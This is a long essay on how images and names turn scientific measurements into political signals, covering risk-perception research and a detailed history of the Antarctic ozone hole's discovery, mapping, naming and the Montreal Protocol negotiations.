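# How vivid images and names turn measurements into political signals: the ozone hole, the Jupiter impacts, the hockey stick graph and AI risk

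## Why some measurements get attention and others do not

Hardly anyone except specialists hears about most measurements of a danger. A few become political signals, meaning that officials and the public treat them as a reason to act, however strong or weak they are as evidence. People who try to explain the difference often credit a picture or a name.

The Antarctic "ozone hole" is the standard example of a measurement that got attention through an image and a name. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985, researchers at the British Antarctic Survey published a four-page paper with a graph of ozone loss over Antarctica, but few newspapers reported it. NASA scientists then mapped the same loss from satellite data, and their map became known around the world. Grevsmühl (2016), in *Images, imagination and the global environment*, argues that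 the map and the metaphor of a hole together made the finding an icon of a global threat.

Writers on risk say that a map of the ozone hole has vividness and salience, which a graph in a journal usually lacks. Vividness is how concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging information is. Salience is how readily something draws and holds attention compared with other matters. People make similar claims about the dark scars that a comet left on Jupiter in 1994, and about the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures whose line turns sharply upward at the end. Lately, people who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence have wanted a similar image.

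### Ease of recall

The usual explanation starts with the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named in *Availability*. People judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who wonders how common divorce is, for instance, will seldom look up the figure and will instead think of the divorces among people she knows. People need not recall the examples, only sense how hard it would be to do so, and they sense this rather well. Students who saw nine letters for seven seconds estimated how many words they could build from them in two minutes. Across sixteen such problems, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the number of words that students actually produced.

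Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Two of the lists contained 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two reversed the sexes. Some listeners wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another group judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Because the numbers of men and women differed by only one, the experiment shows the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size.

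Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested the idea on real dangers. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, pairs of causes of death and asked which was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and by what ratio. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents together, yet only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose stroke. The average student answer put accidents ahead by a factor of 25. More than half of the students thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about twenty times as many. People generally picked the right cause when it was at least twice as common as the other, but there were striking exceptions such as asthma.

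The researchers suspected that newspaper coverage distorted people's estimates of how common different causes of death were. Over 184 days, their local daily reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. This work led to a textbook lesson, which Kahneman repeated decades later, that lurid coverage of dramatic deaths makes readers overestimate how common they are.

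The lesson has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that the original team never tested the pattern statistically, and tested it himself. He also found two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, both of which he had co-written, that measured people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes of death. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's judgements showed a matching error only in the American data from the 1970s. The pooled data favoured there being no such error by a factor of five to seven, depending on how Pachur measured drama. The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. People still seem to have relied on examples that came to mind, but to have given little weight to those they knew only from the news.

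This counts against the simple idea that a widely printed picture raises everyone's estimate of a danger, but it does not settle the matter. First, Pachur allows that the media may still set the public agenda and affect how worried people are, and a political signal depends more on those things than on estimates of annual deaths. Second, his respondents could fall back on a better sample, the cases among people they knew, but there are no such cases for a thinning ozone layer or a comet impact. The news supplies nearly all the examples of such dangers, and we cannot tell from lists of diseases and accidents how people judge risk when that is so.

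### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

Estimates of deaths are only part of how people think about risk. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 study, asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. He reported in *Science* in 1987 that two dimensions captured much of the pattern. One is dread, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, that nobody can observe directly, or that cause harm only after a delay. Nuclear power ranked high on both. Dread mattered more for politics than unfamiliarity did, because people wanted stricter government regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

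Slovic developed the idea of signal value from this, meaning how strongly an event suggests to people that a danger is larger or less controlled than they had thought. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) give the example of a train wreck, which may kill many people but cause little stir beyond their families and friends because people believe they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or in a genetic engineering laboratory, by contrast, can alarm a whole country if people conclude that the managers do not understand what they are handling and that worse may follow.

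Their list of events with potentially high signal value begins with a report that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were depleting the ozone layer. They expected people to conclude that "a new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged". They submitted the article in October 1987, when the ozone hole was already famous, so the entry illustrates their idea but is not a successful prediction. It still suggests an explanation other than images. Even before anyone mapped the ozone loss, it had most of the properties that alarm people, because it was large, unexpected, invisible and caused by an everyday product.

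### How talk enlarges a danger

A measurement passes through many people before it reaches the public. Kasperson and colleagues borrowed a model from communications theory in which each relay strengthens some parts of a message and weakens others. Their relays, which they call amplification stations, include the scientist who first reports the risk, public agencies, journalists, campaign groups and a person's own social circle. Each selects part of the information it receives, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a slightly different version. People respond to what reaches them by protesting, no longer buying a product or demanding a new rule, and the consequences also become news.

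Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the escaped radioactivity would probably kill nobody, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and led to stricter regulation of the whole industry and greater public opposition to it. The same process can also make people less concerned about a danger. Radon gas in houses and driving without a seat belt were well-documented hazards at the time, but they attracted little interest.

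Kasperson and colleagues suggested that a message grows as it spreads because of the volume of coverage, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation, and symbols, such as the mushroom cloud that people associate with nuclear energy. They thought that adding or deleting symbols "may well be the most powerful single means" of amplifying or weakening a message. That claim is nearly the whole case for the importance of icons, but they gave no measurement to support it. They called their framework "fledgling" and said others would have to test it.

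One later test, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, compared physical harm, media coverage and public perception across 128 hazard events. It concluded that social processes did much to shape the social and economic damage, but also that amplification varied systematically with the characteristics of the risks. The second finding suggests that publicity alone does not explain public attention, since the events that the public took up already differed from the ones it ignored. A 2015 experiment came closer to isolating the effect of retelling. Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain of people, and Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite the result as a direct case of amplification.

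*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines this social process with the availability heuristic to explain how public alarm leads to new laws. In an availability cascade, people voice a belief, others find it more plausible because they hear it more often, and so more people voice it. People join in partly because they learn from others and partly because they want to stay on good terms with them. Someone who knows little about a chemical hears her neighbours call it dangerous, reasonably supposes that they know something, and repeats the warning. Another neighbour has private doubts but keeps quiet, or even joins in, to avoid losing friends. As people hear more warnings and fewer doubts, the danger comes to mind more easily.

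Each step here is reasonable on its own, but people count repetitions as if they were independent reports. A satellite map reprinted a thousand times still contains only one set of measurements, just as ten neighbours who all heard the same broadcast provide no more evidence than the broadcast itself.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that a salient event usually starts a cascade, and that people with an agenda try to start or steer one. They call these people availability entrepreneurs and find them in government, business, the media and campaign groups. Environmental organisations, for example, pointed to Chernobyl to argue for tighter regulation, and companies publicised enormous damages awards to argue for changes to the law on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein worry mostly about harmful cascades, such as the American scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, and they propose to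 insulate civil servants better from mass demands. But they also hold that such campaigns often do good by forcing a debate on problems that everybody had neglected. Calling something a cascade therefore describes how a belief spread and leaves open whether it was true.

Pachur's results bear on one half of this mechanism. If people discount what they know only from the news, repetition should change their private estimates less than Kuran and Sunstein supposed. But people may still feel pressure to conform in public. A politician who privately doubts that a danger is serious may vote for a ban once every constituent seems to want one, and that vote counts toward passing the law despite the politician's doubts.

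### Statistics and experience

Repetition can help a danger get attention only once people have started to talk about it. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, Weber (2006) asked why global warming had not yet reached that point with many governments and citizens. Drawing on thirty years of research into decisions, she argued that worry moves people to take precautions, and that recent personal experience strongly influences how they evaluate a risk. People have little fear of a danger they know only from statistics. A householder whose cellar flooded last spring thinks about floods quite differently from a neighbour who has only read that the street has a one per cent chance of flooding each year.

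Weber (2010) observed in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* that people can barely detect a slow shift in average conditions from their own experience. This makes it hard for climate change to get attention. People have to learn about it from scientists' descriptions, and a lack of concern or trust makes that harder. Ozone loss over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, is even further from daily life.

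Weber suggested bringing the danger closer to experience, perhaps by simulating its concrete consequences for people's homes or for places they visit and value. A striking image of a distant danger might work in a similar way, by giving people something to react to when they would otherwise have only a number. This seems the best-founded argument for the power of icons, though Weber was writing about simulations of local harm, and a coloured map of the South Pole is not obviously one of those. She also cautioned that more concern about one risk can mean less concern about others, and that worry "may be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for the behaviour that would reduce the danger.

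### Separating the image from the evidence

These are reasons to expect that the form of a measurement matters, but it is much harder to show that it did on a particular occasion, because an icon usually arrives together with new evidence. If ministers see a map of some danger and sign a treaty a year later, the map may have persuaded them, but so may the fact it shows, which nobody had known a few years earlier and which might have been just as persuasive in a table. We cannot rerun events with the data but without the picture. Experimenters can show the same facts to one group with a picture and to another without, but ratings on a questionnaire are weak evidence of what leads ministers to sign a treaty.

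Grevsmühl argues that without maps and graphs, changes on the scale of the planet would be only data with no conceivable pattern. Scientists themselves need the picture to see the phenomenon. If he is right, the image is part of the evidence as well as its publicity, and one cannot simply remove it to find out how much attention the data alone would have received.

He also remarks that many environmental icons have had little effect on political action despite their fame. People who argue about the subject usually remember the image that came before a treaty and forget equally striking ones that were followed by no action, so a collection of famous successes will exaggerate what images can do. The order of events can also mislead, because officials may already have decided to act when the picture appears, and newspapers may print it because the politics has made the subject interesting.

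Four questions help to keep these possibilities apart in the cases of the ozone hole, Jupiter and the hockey stick:

- What did scientists measure, and how sure of it were they before it had a picture or a name?
- Who made the image or chose the name, and from which data? A scientist who picks colours for a map, a journalist who wants a headline and a campaigner who wants a law have different aims, and the same picture may pass through the hands of all of them.
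- What changed afterwards? Press coverage, public opinion, research money and law can each move without the others, and the dates matter, since a change that began before the image appeared needs another cause.
- What else could explain the change? Fresh measurements may have come in during the same months. A cheap remedy may have turned up, or negotiators may have been close to agreement already.

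## How Antarctic ozone readings became the "ozone hole"

The theory that household chemicals could destroy ozone was eleven years old when the British Antarctic Survey published its graph. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere that holds the ozone layer. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine. According to the chemists' university, a single chlorine atom can destroy 100,000 ozone molecules.

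Scientists expected only a small loss of ozone, and did not expect it to appear first over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on satellite ozone data at NASA, recall the consensus in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The damage would show first about 40 km up, where there is little ozone, so the total amount overhead would fall by only about 1 per cent a decade. They did not expect to see so small a change in the data for at least ten years.

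### The graph from Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone since the 1950s at Halley Bay, a station on an ice shelf. Its instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one much more strongly than the other, so the difference shows how much ozone is overhead. Scientists measure that amount in Dobson units (DU). One DU is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure, so the 300 DU typical of an Antarctic spring in the 1950s would make a layer 3 mm thick.

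The observers wrote their readings on paper sheets and took about ten minutes to work out each ozone value with log tables and a slide rule. They made up to a dozen measurements a day, so a backlog grew. Jonathan Shanklin, then a young physicist at the Survey, describes in the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole* how he supervised colleagues who typed in the sheets and wrote programs to do the calculations.

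Some scientists worried that spray cans or the exhaust of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, might damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely. For an open day in Cambridge, he compared the latest year's values with those from a decade earlier, expecting them to match, but they did not. His boss, Joseph Farman, thought it might be a single odd year. Shanklin worked through the rest of the backlog, plotted each year's lowest spring value on graph paper and found a steady decline. By 1984 the layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, a page by UKRI, Britain's research funding agency. Shanklin had hoped to reassure people, so it seems unlikely that he was looking for an alarming result.

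Farman believed that *Nature* would want an explanation for the decline, and he worked out a possible chemical one. The team sent off the paper around Christmas 1984. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported in sober terms that spring ozone had "fallen considerably" and that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so scientists had to consider chemical causes. The word "hole" does not appear in the abstract.

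They took more trouble over the pictures, as *A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017) shows from Farman's interviews and Shanklin's papers. The best-known graph has one point for each October from 1957 to 1984. For each point, the Survey averaged the readings within each day and then averaged the days, as NERC's *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985* explains. A matching plot for February underneath shows no such fall, so readers could see that the loss came only in spring.

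A companion chart, which Farman said he invented for the paper, follows ozone through the year. Thin lines mark the highest and lowest values recorded at Halley between 1957 and 1973, and Farman called the space between them an "envelope". The daily values for October 1984 lie far below it. Farman later said that readers did not need to know any statistics because "it's perfectly obvious what's going on".

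Some of the graph's dramatic effect came from its proportions. An early draft by Shanklin had a much longer axis for the years, which spread the points out and made the decline look gentle. The published version had a shorter axis, so the same numbers seemed to fall steeply. Choosing the shorter axis was not deceptive, because every graph needs an axis of some length. The envelope chart does not depend on that choice, because a value below every earlier value is still below them at any axis length.

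The team also plotted the amounts of two common CFCs on the October graph, with the scale upside down so that rising CFCs ran downward alongside falling ozone. This comparison was weaker evidence than the ozone readings, because choosing the right scales can easily make two steadily changing quantities match, and in 1985 nobody knew how CFCs could destroy so much ozone in such a cold place. Rival explanations included an upwelling of ozone-poor air and an effect of the solar cycle. Farman answered that winds and temperatures over Halley had not shifted, and Shanklin pointed out that their record covered more than one solar cycle.

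In 1986, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed the missing mechanism in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere cools below −78°C and thin clouds form. Chemical reactions on the surface of the cloud particles turn the chlorine from CFCs into an active form, which breaks down ozone when the sun returns in spring. NASA's research flights in 1987 gave definitive evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. The British team had been right about the cause, but the match on their graph could not have proved it.

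The ozone readings were much more secure. The Survey had used the same type of instrument throughout, calibrated it regularly and missed no year, so it never had to join records from different sources, as researchers must when they estimate past temperatures from tree rings and ice. An official assessment published by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, rejects some people's claim that there was a hole before CFCs were plentiful. The claim is based on a 1958 report that seemed to contradict the team, in which observers at Dumont d'Urville, another Antarctic station, gave spring readings of only 110 to 120 DU. Dobson instruments at several other Antarctic sites found nothing so low that year, and the Dumont d'Urville observers had used a less reliable method with photographic plates.

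### Low readings that others already had

Shigeru Chubachi of Japan's Meteorological Research Institute had also recorded strange ozone readings in Antarctica. From February 1982 to January 1983, he measured ozone at Syowa station, using sunlight in summer and moonlight in winter, and sent up 49 balloons with ozone sensors. He showed the results on a poster at a conference in Greece in 1984. In a comment on the climate science blog RealClimate, Martin Heimann says people at the conference told Chubachi to go back and check his calibration.

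Heimann regrets that histories of the ozone hole rarely credit this work, although the assessment that NOAA publishes names the Japanese among the first to report low values. Chubachi's presentation of his findings may explain some of the neglect. The striking event in the abstract of Chubachi (1984), *Preliminary result of ozone observations at Syowa Station*, is a sudden rise from 240 to 380 DU within 34 hours in late October 1982, which he connected with a warming of the stratosphere. The abstract of the conference version, Chubachi (1985), *A Special Ozone Observation at Syowa Station, Antarctica*, offers only "some preliminary results". Anyone who skimmed these abstracts would have learned about one unusual spring, not a decline over many years.

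NASA's satellites had also recorded the loss. In the popular story, NASA's software discarded the low values as errors, and nobody there knew about them until the British paper made them look again. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a statistics teaching example, notes that people often tell the story as a warning about how to treat outliers. Pukelsheim's *Robustness of statistical gossip and the Antarctic ozone hole* (1990) tried to correct the story within five years of the discovery, with little success. Gavin Schmidt, the climate scientist who wrote the 2017 RealClimate article, admitted that he had repeated the story.

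The software did flag low values, but it kept them on file. It calculated total ozone by comparing the ultraviolet light that reached the satellite with 21 standard profiles, which are typical patterns of how ozone varies with height. These profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 DU. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it marked any below 180 DU as doubtful.

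NASA was about nine months behind with its data and only reached the October 1983 readings in the summer of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team noticed the mass of flagged readings within hours. They first suspected the satellite, which was designed to last one year and was now in its sixth, but soon ruled that out. They then looked for ground measurements. The South Pole station, which they trusted, had reported about 300 DU for the same month, roughly twice the satellite's figure. Its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument, an error that was discovered later. Halley's readings would have exposed the mistake, but the Survey had not sent them to the world archive that NASA used.

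New data from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite readings. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague, where Pawan Bhartia showed the first map of the hole in August 1985, three months after the British paper came out.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own group, but the date of the abstract supports them. Farman, who was scornful about NASA's handling of the data, recalled that NASA knew of the loss by "something like January" 1985, by which time the team had already sent in its abstract. Shanklin still holds that NASA's scientists missed the hole partly because they had not looked at the data their quality control was rejecting. That may be fair for the months before they processed the October 1983 data, but it does not fit what happened afterwards.

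The letters between the two sides suggest that poor communication caused more delay than the software did. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 DU. Wallops replied that it had forwarded his letter to a colleague, but there is no record that anyone passed it to the Goddard Space Flight Center, which ran the ozone instruments. Goddard could not have answered yet anyway, because it had not processed that spring's readings.

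### From readings to a map

The Prague map showed that the ozone loss covered a continent, whereas the Halley graph showed the loss only at a single place, which by luck lies close to its centre. Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that after the British paper people had no idea how large an area the loss covered.

NASA's scientists made the picture by combining one day's readings from the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer, an instrument on the Nimbus 7 satellite that took about 140,000 readings a day. Their standard profiles stopped at 200 DU, so they extrapolated them to lower values. This made the lowest values on the first map somewhat inaccurate, but a modern map of the same day has the same basic pattern.

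They drew the map as if from above the South Pole, so the ozone loss appears as a compact patch in the middle. On an ordinary wall map, Antarctica is a strip along the bottom, and a loss centred on it would stretch across the map's whole width.

Contour lines made the patch look like a pit. They join places with equal amounts of ozone, just as the lines on a hiking map join places of equal height. Around a low point they form nested rings, like those that mark a hollow or a peak on a hiking map. Grevsmühl thinks the contours allowed people to speak of a "hole" by separating areas with different amounts of ozone. He made a similar argument earlier in *The Creation of Global Imaginaries*, which traces such lines back through the history of atmospheric science.

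The team then added colour to make a false-colour map, in which colours stand for measured values rather than what the eye would see. An astronaut looking down on Antarctica would see ice and cloud, with no sign of missing ozone. The earliest maps used light blue where ozone was plentiful and yellow and red where the loss was severe. Most current ones use red and pink for plentiful ozone and blue and purple for the loss, so red no longer signals danger. The maps stayed famous despite this change, which suggests that their success did not depend on any particular colour.

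Smooth colour also makes the measurements look continuous in space and time, although the satellite took separate readings. NASA strengthened this impression by animating the maps. In 1989 its Goddard centre issued a forty-minute video atlas covering ten years, which showed the hole widening and closing with the seasons. Goddard had set up a scientific visualisation studio in 1988, and Grevsmühl, citing the historian Neil Maher, says the success of the ozone pictures inspired the studio.

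Bhartia's talk in Prague also included two ozone maps for the same date, 3 October, four years apart. They showed a large drop over Antarctica and no visible change nearer the equator, whereas models had predicted a slight decline in the global total. The talk therefore gave new evidence as well as a striking image.

### Where the hole begins

NASA Earth Observatory explains that "hole" is a metaphor, since no place is empty of ozone. Scientists have to choose which contour on the map marks the hole's edge. They use 220 DU because, according to NASA, they had not observed lower values before 1979. But Bhartia and McPeters recall satellite readings of 200 DU over Antarctica from as early as 1970, so the limit is more arbitrary than that explanation suggests.

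The choice of edge matters most in years when the loss was small. The lowest ozone value in 1979 was 194 DU, on 30 September, so there was a small hole that year if the edge is set at 220 DU but none if it is set at 190 DU. In 2008 the lowest value was 100 DU, so there was a hole by either standard, though its size depends on which one is used.

A simplified example shows roughly how much the size can change. Suppose the hole is a circle on a flat surface and ozone rises by 5 DU for every 100 km from the lowest point. In 2008, ozone would then reach 220 DU at 2,400 km, and a circle with that radius covers about 18.1 million square kilometres. Only the two minimum values are real measurements. The areas in the table are calculated from the invented slope and are not the true areas of the hole.

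| Edge of the hole | Area in 1979 (lowest value 194 DU) | Area in 2008 (lowest value 100 DU) |
|---|---|---|
| 190 DU | No hole | 10.2 million km² |
| 220 DU | 0.85 million km² | 18.1 million km² |
| 250 DU | 3.9 million km² | 28.3 million km² |

In this example, raising the edge by 30 DU makes the 2008 hole about half as large again, and lowering it by 30 DU makes the hole a little under half smaller. The choice of edge also affects the measured growth between the two years. The hole becomes about 21 times larger with the edge at 220 DU, but only about seven times larger at 250 DU. The lowest ozone value fell by 94 DU wherever the edge is set, so a critic could dispute the size of the hole without casting doubt on the loss of ozone. Comparisons between years, such as those based on the yearly figures in NASA's *Antarctic Ozone Hole Maximum Area, 1979-2025*, need to use the same edge throughout.

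### Who called it a hole

Writers usually credit the name to Rowland, one of the two chemists behind the 1974 theory. RealClimate says he coined it some months before it appeared in print. He helped publicize the map, which he borrowed from Donald Heath of NASA at a meeting of ozone scientists in Salzburg in late August 1985 and later passed to the *New York Times*. He had a stake in the map, because it seemed to bear out a danger he had been warning about for eleven years.

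The newspaper published Walter Sullivan's report on 7 November 1985 under the headline "Low Ozone Level Found Above Antarctica". The headline did not contain the new name, and the editors gave the story little prominence, placing it on page B21. According to RealClimate, the article was the first to use the word "hole" in public, and it gave a fair account of the dispute about what was causing the loss. Grevsmühl describes the accompanying picture as a simplified contour map with a glaring black hole over the continent. Bhartia and McPeters say it was the image from Prague, which shows 1 October 1983, while RealClimate says it showed a slightly different day.

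Bhartia told Hansen that after his talk in Prague "all hell broke loose, particularly in the media". But the *New York Times* report, which RealClimate calls the first in the media to show NASA's results, came more than two months after the talk. Bhartia was speaking 27 years later and may have remembered the events as closer together than they were.

In an interview for the British Library, parts of which a reader quoted under the RealClimate article, Farman instead traced the name to a NASA press release. He supposed that reporters in Washington had asked questions and someone had answered that it looked like a hole. He remembered seeing the word in the *Washington Post* and added that "no-one quite owns up to it".

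Neither version is well documented. RealClimate gives no source for its claim that Rowland coined the term, and Farman was partly guessing about events 25 years in the past. He also thought NASA had drawn its maps in October 1985, but Bhartia had already shown one in August. Both stories could be true, because "hole" is an obvious word for a dark patch inside closed rings, and several people may have thought of it separately. The assessment that NOAA publishes says only that the term arose as a description of the satellite images.

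The British team soon accepted the name. Farman (1987) used it, still in quotation marks, in the abstract of *Recent measurements of total ozone at British Antarctic Survey stations*. Shanklin thinks the name helped the public to care, because people feel a hole needs filling, but he counts it as only one of several reasons for the treaty that followed. The metaphor is misleading in one respect, because the ozone hole opens every spring and fills in again as summer comes, rather than staying open until someone mends it.

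### Who emitted the CFCs

NASA's maps showed the ozone loss over Antarctica but nothing that connected it with factories or consumers. Grevsmühl found that none of NASA's pictures included the pollutants or the places they came from, although emissions were very unevenly spread across the world. The British team had at least plotted the amounts of CFCs on their graph.

The sources of CFCs were well known. Karim Ahmed writes in his preface to Rowland and Molina (2001), *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle*, that more than two-thirds of all CFCs in the 1960s and 1970s went into aerosol cans for products such as deodorant and shaving cream. The United States had phased out that use by the late 1970s, but by the early 1980s production was rising again to supply air conditioners and refrigerators. A map of emissions would have shown the warning colours over the countries where people made and used these products.

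Others sometimes added what NASA had left out. Schröder's *How is the hole in the ozone layer?* describes a 1987 cover of the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* that showed a gaping black hole in a blue sky and a giant spray can. Readers could tell from the can which kind of product to blame, but not which companies or countries. Grevsmühl sees a wider problem of power, since few institutions have the satellites to make a picture of the whole planet, and those that do decide what goes into it. Diplomats who had to decide whose production to cut needed figures that the maps did not provide.

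## What the ozone hole changed in public opinion and in the Montreal Protocol

On 16 September 1987, less than two years after the *New York Times* printed its map, the main countries that made and used CFCs signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut their production. Many accounts treat the hole as the cause of the treaty. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a briefing from a Canadian policy institute, describes a world "struck with fear" by the discovery and leaders who then acted together.

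### The broken shield

The best-known argument that the hole changed public opinion comes from the sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*. He asked why the ozone hole produced some public understanding and concern when climate change did not. Ungar assumed that most people know little science and will continue to, because specialised knowledge keeps growing and they have few reasons to keep up. In his view, they will learn about a scientific danger only if it resembles something they already understand and seems to threaten them soon.

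The ozone hole seemed familiar because of what Ungar calls a bridging metaphor, an idea from popular culture that lets people understand a scientific one. Journalists routinely described the ozone layer as a shield. Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* compares the ozone layer to the shields around the spaceship in *Star Trek*. Viewers knew that a ship without shields is open to enemy fire, and only had to replace the enemy's weapons with the sun's rays.

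The risk of skin cancer made the threat from ozone loss seem close. Ungar says the ozone hole became a "hot crisis", meaning that people felt an immediate, concrete risk that mattered in their everyday lives. In his view, climate change had neither a bridging metaphor nor this urgency.

His figures also show that the amount of publicity cannot explain why people understood ozone loss better than climate change. Pongiglione (2012) reports them in *The key role of causal explanation in the climate change issue*. Climate change had twice as many stories as ozone loss on the evening news of the three big American networks and about the same coverage in the *New York Times*. It was also the subject of more than twice as many congressional hearings and publications.

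Pongiglione also cites evidence from schools that people understood ozone depletion. In a survey of 1,701 pupils aged 11 to 16, 80 per cent knew that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. About 70 per cent of the youngest and 90 per cent of the oldest knew that a thinner layer would make skin cancer more likely. Swedish pupils were confused about what ozone was but understood that it was a barrier and that less of it let more radiation through. The researchers in the Swedish study thought the greenhouse effect was harder because it requires pupils to understand wavelengths, the conservation of energy and steady states.

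Some people also acted on what they knew. Campaigners in Berkeley, California, boycotted foam packaging made with CFCs in 1987, and activists persuaded McDonald's to stop using it. The next year, European environmental and consumer groups threatened a boycott too.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Researchers published the school surveys between 1994 and 2000, after years of lessons and news about ozone, so the pupils may have learned from their teachers what Ungar credits to popular culture. Pongiglione concedes that avoiding a product takes little effort. She also cites Australians' greater use of sunscreen, but Australia's "Slip! Slop! Slap!" campaign against sunburn began in 1980, five years before anyone reported the hole.

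The shield metaphor had also been in use for a decade when NASA drew its map of the hole. *Coping with Change*, a 1988 Wilson Quarterly article, notes that Americans had discussed the thinning of the "ozone shield" on and off since the 1970s. The metaphor may well have helped people understand ozone loss, but because it came first, Ungar's argument is only partly about the hole.

It is also hard to say in advance what counts as a bridging metaphor. A greenhouse is at least as familiar as a spaceship's shield, and Vice lists blankets, bathtubs and loaded dice among the many other comparisons people have tried for the climate. If we decide that a metaphor "resonated" only after seeing that the public cared, we cannot use it to explain why the public cared.

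Finally, Ungar compares only two problems, and they differ in much more than their metaphors. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a post on an environmental law blog, argues that greenhouse gas emissions will fall when there are reliable and profitable substitutes for fossil fuels. It adds that the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay the wealthy emitters to stop. Switching from a spray can to a roll-on deodorant was much easier for a household than giving up a car or a gas boiler would be, and people may be more willing to worry about a problem that they can solve without giving up much.

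### From the spray-can ban to the London amendments

The dates rule out some of what people say about the treaty.

| Date | Event | What scientists knew about Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | Nobody had reported a loss |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs | The British team had submitted its paper but *Nature* had not published it |
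| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the Halley Bay readings | A large spring loss, cause unknown |
| November 1985 | The *New York Times* prints the first map in the press | The loss covers a continent, cause disputed |
| Late 1986 | Negotiations on limits begin | Several rival explanations |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Research aircraft are still taking measurements |
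| October 1987 | Scientists announce the first results of the flights | High chlorine and the worst loss so far |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports | CFCs are to blame |
| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to phase out CFCs | The cause is settled |

The American ban on CFC spray cans came seven years before the discovery of the ozone hole. Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, points out that Congress and regulators acted on a hypothesis and model calculations, without measurements of any change in the atmosphere. The law required only a "reasonable expectation" of harm. Industry objected to regulating a product on pure theory. Rowland lectured around the country, and the idea of replacing CFCs in spray cans became popular with consumers and lawmakers.

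American policy was moving again before the science was certain. In *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, Morris (2021) credits a legal petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with forcing the US Environmental Protection Agency to draw up a plan for the ozone layer. Regulation therefore did not require the image of the hole, at least in the United States. The image might still have helped turn the Vienna Convention, which only committed governments to cooperate, into a treaty with limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

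### Did the negotiators ignore the hole?

Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate about the talks in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. He recalled that most scientists at the time considered the hole "an anomaly", because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. The case for limits rested on those models, which predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing rates of emission. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Benedick found the treaty remarkable because governments accepted real costs to prevent a danger that was still speculative.

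The treaty's terms fit his account. The Montreal Protocol called for countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, which would not have closed the hole, because some CFCs stay in the air for more than a century. Suppose the air holds 100 units of such a gas, loses 1 unit a year and gains 4 from factories. If the factories halve their emissions, the air still gains 2 units a year and loses 1, so the total keeps rising. Halving emissions makes more sense as a precaution against the slow ozone loss that the models predicted, although it was also a compromise with governments that wanted to do less.

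Benedick has a stake in this story, since it reflects well on diplomats like him. In the same testimony, he also repeats the discredited story that NASA's computers automatically rejected the low readings. But other negotiators also said that they had set the hole aside, and the timing gave them good reason to. If they had based the treaty on the hole and the research flights had then found a natural cause, their opponents could have demanded that they abandon it.

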